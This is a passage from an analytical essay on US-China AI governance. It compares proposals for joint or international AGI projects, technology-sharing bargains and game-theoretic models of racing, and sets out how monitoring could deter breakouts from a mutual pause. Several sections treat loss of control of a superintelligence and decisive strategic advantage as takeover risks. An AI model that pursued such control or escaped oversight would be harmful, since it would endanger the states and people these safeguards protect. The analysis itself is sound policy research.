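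The author who replied said Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private computing and dropped its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. The author conceded that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the alternatives are worse because under them fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about it. Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that the governments and companies carrying out the plan could agree among themselves to keep the controls and abandon the protections.

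Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison for their own agreement. If development continues, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse of the agreement by defining inspectors' powers narrowly, making the system transparent and requiring several countries to approve its use. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away, or will never give its owners that much power, would see the agreement as new surveillance to prevent a remote danger.

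The MIRI draft would intrude less on most people's lives, at least at first. Inspectors would mainly need to know whether large clusters were training new models, and could ignore people's conversations with existing models. AI researchers would lose much more, because the state could forbid their work and question them about it. If research restrictions failed and dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, enforcement would require monitoring consumer computers, including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues say this might not be possible and would be morally undesirable even if it were.

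## The view that rivals should build or share advanced AI together

A limit on AI requires both states to give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI. Under other proposals, the states would continue development and share the results. States race partly because they fear the winner will shut them out of the benefits, so a state that was sure of getting them anyway would have less reason to race. The most modest proposal is for the United States and China to exchange research on safety, and the most ambitious is for them to build frontier AI in one laboratory.

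### A joint laboratory

When two states agree to build fewer missiles, they can spend the money they save on schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that an agreement to stop building AI offers no such reward, because the models with military uses would also cure diseases and create wealth. But a model is computer code, so a second country can use a copy without depriving the first of it. If the leader handed over each new model, its rival would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage.

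A promise to share would be hard to believe, since a government could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and having both governments put their AI funding into the new laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. As long as it stayed ahead of every other laboratory, each government could be confident that its rival had nothing better.

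The two governments would have equal access, but Goldstein and Salib don't say how they would settle a disagreement over whether a model was safe to release. They also don't propose banning other laboratories. A government could take what its researchers had learned and start a secret project at home, and the main obstacle would be the cost of beating a laboratory backed by two superpowers. That cost would fall once the joint model could do AI research, because either government could use its own copy to develop a successor.

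The joint laboratory would also have to outpace private companies, and international projects tend to be slow. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that ITER, a fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups may overtake it.

Copying a model is almost free, but running each copy takes chips. Goldstein and Salib would therefore have the two countries divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a country with one ten-thousandth as much could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. In May 2025, the United States had a share of about 75% and China about 15%. To equalize them, the United States would have to hand over two-fifths of its share, leaving each country with about 45%, or let China's stock grow fivefold. It is hard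 to imagine the United States agreeing to either while it restricts sales of individual chips.

### An international project

A different approach would put the most advanced AI work under an international body and forbid it elsewhere. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and a global cap on compute. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a monopoly faces some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

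The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train models outside it using more than 10²⁷ operations, which is 1,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

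The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine together would only just reach two-thirds. But companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, which would carry no votes. If they bought all 23%, and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders to make a major decision.

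MacAskill's plan leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that Washington would refuse to include it. China could buy shares and join later, and Taiwan would also stay out of the founding group to make this easier. The plan is therefore closer to Amodei's coalition of democracies than to a partnership between rivals. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training would lose all trade related to AI. China would care most about the sovereignty promise, but it would be worth little if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, because China could no longer enforce it.

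Most of the safeguards against a member leaving with the technology are aimed at the United States, which would host half the data centres. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could unlock them without at least six founders. MacAskill qualifies this proposal with "if technically feasible". A model normally needs its weights in usable form while it runs, so the arrangement would protect a stored copy better than one already running in an American data centre.

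Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents the satellite network as proof that several countries can build a technology of great commercial and strategic value together. Domestic satellite systems began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, followed by regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its owners privatised it in 2001. Although competing telephone links did no harm, an AGI project that lost its monopoly would be back in a race, so this later history is less encouraging.

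Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished, with no current plans to continue it. It also includes the narrower idea of a monopoly on only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Companies could still develop AI for forecasting or ethical deliberation, so they and other countries would have less reason to resist. MacAskill is unsure whether developers could separate the dangerous capabilities from the others.

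### A convention before the critical stage

MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, also from Forethought, proposes that countries share some decisions about AI while each developer keeps its own models. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries could send delegates to the convention if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say.

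A month is a small part of a seven- or eight-month lead. MacAskill concedes that it might be too much if the lead were much shorter, and that it would give other countries an extra month to steal the weights. The reply is that those countries would gain more from a place at the convention than from theft, but a government that stole the weights in secret could still attend.

It is also unclear why the United States would obey the treaties afterwards if it became far more powerful than everyone else. MacAskill answers that it might choose to, or that the delegates could require an international project to carry out any further development. In the second case, the convention would lead to the Intelsat plan and face all of that plan's difficulties.

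### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could instead keep building alone and share only part of what it learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to find when a rival would stop racing in return for that knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

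In the model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research may produce an advance in "basic AI", which is useful in itself, or an accident that harms both states. If both states have an advance, they split its benefit, and if only one has it, that state gets all of it. Any advance by the leading state might turn out to be transformative AI, which brings a lasting gain to the state that develops it first and a lasting loss to the other. Neither state knows how many advances it will take to reach transformative AI.

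Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older advance each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

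No court has to enforce this deal, because the laggard could start racing again if the leader stopped sharing, and the sharing keeps the laggard close enough for that threat to matter. Cash can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer compete, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing earlier, the leader would then stop paying earlier still, and the deal could fail from the start. Stafford and Trager also find other cases where only cash works.

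For the deal to hold, the gap between the two states must be neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind may prefer to race for transformative AI, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and may prefer to stop sharing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching transformative AI first instead of second is worth 100. Basic AI is worth 15 to the laggard, which can get it free through the deal or spend 10 developing it. The deal is then worth 15 to the laggard, and racing is worth 5 plus 100 times its chance of winning. If the leader stops sharing, it gains 8 by keeping its latest advances to itself, but loses 3 through accidents in the race that follows, plus 100 times the laggard's chance of winning.

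| Laggard's position | Its chance of winning a race | Value of the deal to the laggard | Value of racing to the laggard | Leader's gain if it stops sharing | Leader's loss if it stops sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 20% | 15 | 25 | 8 | 23 | Laggard races |
| Some way behind | 8% | 15 | 13 | 8 | 11 | Deal holds |
| Far behind | 2% | 15 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Leader stops sharing |

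With these numbers, the deal holds only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 5% and 10%. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is far behind would accept the deal, but it knows the leader would break it, so it races, because racing is still worth more to it than doing nothing. In one case they calculate, the deal holds only if the laggard is exactly two advances behind.

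Surprisingly, lower stakes can make a deal impossible. If the prize were worth 8 instead of 100, the laggard would accept the deal however close the race was. But the leader would share only if the laggard had at least a 62.5% chance of winning, and a state that is behind has less than an even chance. A deal would also be impossible if the leader gained 15 by withholding basic AI, because it would share only when the laggard's chance was at least 12%, and at those odds the laggard would rather race. If basic AI were worth less to the laggard than the cost of research, a laggard far enough behind would drop out without a deal.

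Such a bargain can last even if one state cannot see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager first consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, or accidents are harmful enough, secret research isn't worthwhile. They then consider a leader that can hide its discoveries. The leader promises to hand over one advance at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. Both versions work for some parameter values and fail for others. Neither covers the case where both states are hiding something, and Stafford and Trager accept that a real agreement would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

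For the United States and China, the main difficulty is that the laggard has to give up its chance of winning. China would receive useful technology for some years, but the United States would then reach transformative AI first. In the model, a state would accept this deal only if it would probably lose the race anyway. Chinese models are only months behind, so Chinese leaders may think their chances are too good to trade away, especially if they believe they would lose their independence by coming second.

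Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the superpowers added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some states joined the treaty to get this help, but studies also find that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because a model that is good at ordinary programming already helps somewhat in building its successor.

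### Joint safety research

Sharing only safety research would require much less of both governments. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly gained from avoiding an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

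Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to control one has reason to give the method away, which it could do without an agreement, and other states have reason to use it. Joint research would also raise the chance that whoever first deployed superintelligence knew how to align it. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed.

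The comparison with nuclear locks is weak because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI do what its developer wants also makes it a better product and weapon. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. It also improved performance. Other safety work could expose secrets. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may involve sensitive knowledge about such weapons. A partner could also hide a back door in software the two countries built together.

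These risks vary by subject, and Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may suit rivals best. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author. Governments have cooperated much less. The Associated Press reported that the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is also meant for discussing risks and benefits. It could therefore allow this kind of exchange, but it involves much less cooperation than a joint laboratory would.

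Safety research alone would not slow the race, and a government with more confidence in its control methods might build stronger systems sooner. The research is probably still worth doing by a humanitarian standard, provided it reduces the danger of each system by more than the danger added by building the next one sooner.

### Theft of know-how

American critics would expect China to take whatever it could from a joint project. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, recalled the hope after a meeting between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that China might give up cyberespionage for commercial gain. That hope followed years of intrusions, including a 2009 campaign that took intellectual property from American technology companies. Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies' successes increasingly reflect a state-backed campaign to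 steal American AI technology. Anthropic, for example, accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

Goldstein and Salib reply that if both countries need to advance together, it helps when ideas leak between their researchers. They had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's rapid progress was a reason to collaborate. If China will have an American idea within months anyway, the United States loses little by sharing it.

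The reply is reasonable while the partnership lasts. If it broke down, each country would keep everything its researchers had learned, and the race would resume with two better-informed competitors. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a defender of the plan suggested limiting membership, demanding strong security and distributing the weights only in encrypted pieces. These measures protect a model much better than they protect the ideas researchers remember.

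Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Its first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. An American official worried about China's military would give more weight to the founding of the company, while someone who wanted better AI for everyone might give more to the invention.

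### Concentration of power

A single project would end the race by removing competition, which is also a check on power. Forethought accepts that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. This is one reason MacAskill wants several democracies in charge, since each would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. The founding treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But whoever controlled the project by then might have little need to renegotiate.

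A joint American and Chinese laboratory would preserve the balance of power between those two countries, but every other country would face both of them. The Intelsat plan reserves 10% of its shares for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9%, despite having more than a sixth of the world's people. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy more shares to get one. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

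Stafford and Trager make a related point about their own bargain, which they judge only by its value to the two states. They write that humanity might be better off with a complete ban on the most dangerous technologies, and that a deal slowing useful advances in other technologies could leave people elsewhere worse off.

### What the leader would give up

Goldstein and Salib say that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world". That understates the sacrifice for anyone who wants democracies to stay ahead. Their proposed laboratory would adapt one of its two models to China's "political context and values", which could mean giving the Chinese government the best available tools for censorship and surveillance. China would develop good tools for this anyway, but an American government would find it much harder to defend having helped.

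The United States would give up less under the Intelsat plan, and MacAskill thinks it could gain by joining. Its allies would share the expense, send researchers and guarantee its supply of chips. They could also pressure Washington, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German companies make equipment and parts that American AI depends on. MacAskill considers such pressure unlikely today but more plausible if allied governments believed that AGI was close and that the United States might keep it for itself.

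Both projects might bring superintelligence sooner. The joint laboratory would aim to have the world's largest stock of compute, and the Intelsat project would fund much larger training runs than companies would. MacAskill would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for developers who could slow down or stop at the dangerous points. The trade is good only if the members would actually stop. If a coalition excluded China and China kept training, the coalition would have the same reason to continue that the United States has now.

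## When mutual restraint serves each state's own interest

A limit on AI, or a plan to share it, is more likely to last if it is the better choice even for a government that cares only about itself. Whether it is depends mainly on how much a state could gain by racing while its rival held back. If that gain is large enough, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, they are in a trust dilemma.

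### The temptation to race alone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries, one of which will develop AGI first. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

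A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one-half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, losing 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, it prefers the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it, and the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Despite their report's title, they describe both games and leave open which one the United States and China are in.

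Sharing the benefits of AI would raise B and so weaken the temptation. Leaks would weaken it too, because a country gains less by going faster if its rival can soon copy the results.

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, although they mention linking them as a possible extension. Katzke and Futerman base their case on that link. They argue that the sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive strategic advantage would leave developers little time to learn how to control the AI. They add that a system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, and that the few people who commanded it could use it to overthrow their own government.

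A state leading the race to superintelligence won't stay ahead for long if a rival's spies can steal its work, and if they can't, the rival may decide to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack and doubt all of them. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have nobody to race. The leader might hide its progress, but large data centres and their power use are hard to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader could not slow down for safety without risking its lead.

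This is a good reply to anyone who counts on a decisive advantage and ignores the dangers that come with it, but it doesn't show that the dangers outweigh the advantage. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer restraint, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build the superintelligence. They would hold back only if restraint lowered the chance that China would build one to below 10%.

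A state that wants only security gains nothing by defeating a rival that is holding back, so almost any extra danger from racing gives it a reason to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only security, a view political scientists call defensive realism. The Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" suggests that it wants more than that, and a government that values dominance for its own sake will accept some danger to get it.

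### How much danger is enough

We can calculate how much from Gan's payoffs. In the formulas below, Y is what a state gets from surviving, Z is the extra value of full control, and χ is the state's share of control if both states do the same thing. Advancing costs a state c for development, and pausing costs it a smaller amount, d. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does, and p₂ if both do.

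| What happens | Payoff to the state | In Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| The state advances alone | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| The rival advances alone | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Advancing alone is worth 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8, where p₁ is the risk from a lone race. This falls below the 2.5 from a mutual pause once p₁ is above 0.34. Gan doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the formulas. Gan assumes a 20% risk for a lone race, which puts the states in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk were above 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, they would be in a trust dilemma.

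A pause is still hard to achieve when the risk is just above the 34% threshold, because racing alone is then almost as good for a state as a mutual pause. The state would need to be nearly certain that its rival was pausing. The next table shows how much less confidence it needs as the risk rises, assuming that a race by one state is as dangerous as a race by both.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | How likely the rival must be to pause |
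|---|---|
| Below 34% | Racing is better even if the rival is certain to pause |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% or more | Pausing is at least as good whatever the rival does |

Two people who accept Gan's other numbers could therefore disagree about the game because they estimate the danger differently. Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10–25% risk is below the threshold. Kokotajlo thinks the present race is more likely than not to end in a loss of control. At that level of risk, a government should pause if it sees even a one-in-three chance that its rival will pause too.

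The two states' combined payoff has no such threshold, because any risk at all makes it lower when one state races alone than when both pause.

The 34% figure depends heavily on how much a government values control. If full control were worth twice as much as survival instead of four times as much, racing alone would stop being attractive at a risk of 20%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who posts online as ikaxas, makes the same point with a simpler model in which nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. ikaxas finds that the game becomes a trust dilemma when the risk is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. The threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

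Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can retaliate against a nuclear attack, but one that has refrained from building a superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with when its rival switches one on. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%. Ikaxas replies that the harm of losing does not affect this threshold, because a state that compares racing alone with a mutual pause does not lose in either case.

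That answer is correct, but the harm of losing affects how much trust a state needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk is 20%. If losing is worth −1, ikaxas's model implies that a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is worth −3, the threshold rises to 62%. A government that dreads Chinese or American rule could therefore be in a trust dilemma and still reasonably decide to race. Its leaders may also want the prize for themselves. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, for an ageing leader, winning could mean living almost forever.

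In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage might require a lead of many steps in capability, which theft or sabotage could prevent. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

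These numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw. Racing alone is now exactly as good as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should race. But they count the catastrophic risks only when both states race, and a state that races alone could also lose control of its AI. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own. Counting either that risk or those benefits would make mutual restraint better than racing alone and turn the game into a trust dilemma.

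Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the payoffs don't account for how racing gives a rival a reason to race too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish competitors. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

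More danger does not always make cooperation easier, though. Suppose that in Gan's example one state racing alone still creates a 20% risk, but a second racer raises it above 53%. Each state would then most prefer to race alone, but would hold back if its rival were already racing. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state has a reason to commit to racing early so that the other gives way. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic for AGI, but they also assume that two countries racing is no more dangerous than one.

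### More competitors and more information

States that do race can still choose how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can finish sooner by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead.

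Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that the state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile.

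American and Chinese models are only months apart, so telling each government exactly what the other's best models can do might make both less careful. That is a reason to limit what inspections reveal. An inspector can check whether a rival has stopped training new models without learning how good its unreleased ones are.

### Time to react

As Jervis noted, repeated play can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and if it doesn't, the countries choose again. A country can hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate in every later round.

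In the earlier example, accelerating alone brings a gain of 2 and the shared cost is 1. A country that cheats improves its odds of winning only if AGI arrives in the round when it first cheats. After that its rival accelerates too, so the odds are even again and both still face the shared cost. If we ignore any profits from ordinary AI along the way, cheating is therefore worth 2 times the chance that AGI arrives in that first round, minus 1. If that chance is below 50%, the country does better by keeping its word, although the same numbers produced a prisoner's dilemma when each country chose only once.

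Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats is more likely to win the race before its rival can respond. The rival also has to notice the cheating before it can respond. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to verify each other's commitments.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan calculates how much monitoring would be needed and whether the two states would pay for it. The calculation assumes that they have agreed to a 36-month pause and that one of them is considering a breakout. The other state would have w months to discover the breakout and restart its own development. If monitoring uncovers a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of finding nothing in that time is e^(−mw).

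A state that gets away with a breakout receives 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, both end up racing and it receives 1.0. Complying is worth 2.5, so a state will comply if:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This holds when e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Taking logarithms, m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, the states need only 0.032 findings a month to deter a breakout, even though that rate would catch one in time only 32% of the time. This is enough because a successful breakout would add 0.7 to the cheat's payoff, while detection would take away 1.5. The rival's threat to restart is also believable, because restarting gives it 1.0 and continuing to wait gives it 0.6. In a game of chicken, the rival would prefer to wait, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout.

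The second limit is how much each state will spend on monitoring. Gan assumes that m findings a month cost each state 27m. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause, so m can be at most about 0.056. The required monitoring rate, 0.383/w, stays within this limit only if the response window, w, is at least 6.89 months.

Deterring a rational government takes much less monitoring than guarding against one that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would succeed. Reducing this to 10% would require six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. The resulting loss to each state would be about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

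Even adequate monitoring does not guarantee a pause, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and monitoring in effect turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a state neither gains nor loses by cheating, so the slightest doubt about its rival would lead it to race. With 0.05 findings a month, which costs 1.35, it would keep to the pause if it thought its rival was at least 43% likely to do the same. It can therefore be worth paying for more checks than deterrence strictly requires.

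### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the spread of the leader's ideas. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and relies more on its own slower research.

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which doubles the speed of research every year for a given level of AI. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same model as one that cheats early, but it has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader has less time to respond, so it needs to detect breakouts faster, which makes monitoring more expensive.

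| When the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.89 months. Comparing the two countries' models would give no warning of this, because the gap between them would not have changed.

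Gan then varies the example:

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold even at the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot hold even at the start |

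If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, a cheat would need more time to catch up than remains in the 36-month pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would need a response window of nearly 14 months, but they have only 12.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Bringing it up to the leader's level cuts the risk during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same cut in the payoff calculation lowers p₀ from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive and both states will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Requiring matched research would cost the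 states little extra if the inspectors who checked the pause could also check the research.

If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and a pause could begin only if monitoring were cheaper. American export controls that keep China short of chips therefore give the United States more time to respond to a Chinese breakout. Better security also helps, since halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower would add 2.9 months to its catch-up time.

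But a stronger leader can reduce the follower's interest in a deal. In Gan's main example, the states share control equally if both race. If the leader could instead expect 60% of control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the pause could hold only until month 2.9. Gan doesn't combine this effect with the extra response time. A longer American lead could leave Beijing with too little reason to keep an agreement, even if it helped Washington negotiate one.

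Davidson prefers freezing the number of chips to letting them multiply. A freeze would keep growth in their number from shortening the window, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan also simulates the risk of catastrophe, which is 80% if both states race at full speed. A mutual pause with safety research lowers the risk to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the risk is 29%, nearly as low as with a mutual pause, but a longer pause by the leader alone would let the follower overtake it. On these figures, the leader needs its rival's cooperation mainly to extend the pause beyond a year.

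These results assume that once the first state finishes developing top-expert AI, it can end the danger from the second state's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. If the second state carries on instead, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% rather than 7%. A pause may therefore achieve little if the second state then races without restraint.

The payoffs use milder risks than the simulation. When Gan uses the simulated risks instead, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less deadly, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A pause can also fail because a race is not dangerous enough. In a safer scenario, where a mutual race carries a 28% risk, the states gain too little from pausing to justify monitoring, and the agreement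 can hold for only about three days. At half the monitoring cost, it could last 5.3 months.

The model also treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce the leader. States that doubted such a lead would be useful would have less reason to cheat or to fear cheating.

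Gan's dates depend on judgements and assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month period of rapid progress, the 75% risk from one country racing at full speed, and the follower's six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the monitoring cost and assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the pause can hold only until month 12.4. Gan says there is no evidence on what values to give survival and control.

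When Gan varies the main inputs one at a time, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring change the date most. Both are easier to study than how much a government values control over its rival. Engineers can count chips, build monitoring equipment, and test how reliably it detects a hidden training run.

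## Whether cheating could be detected

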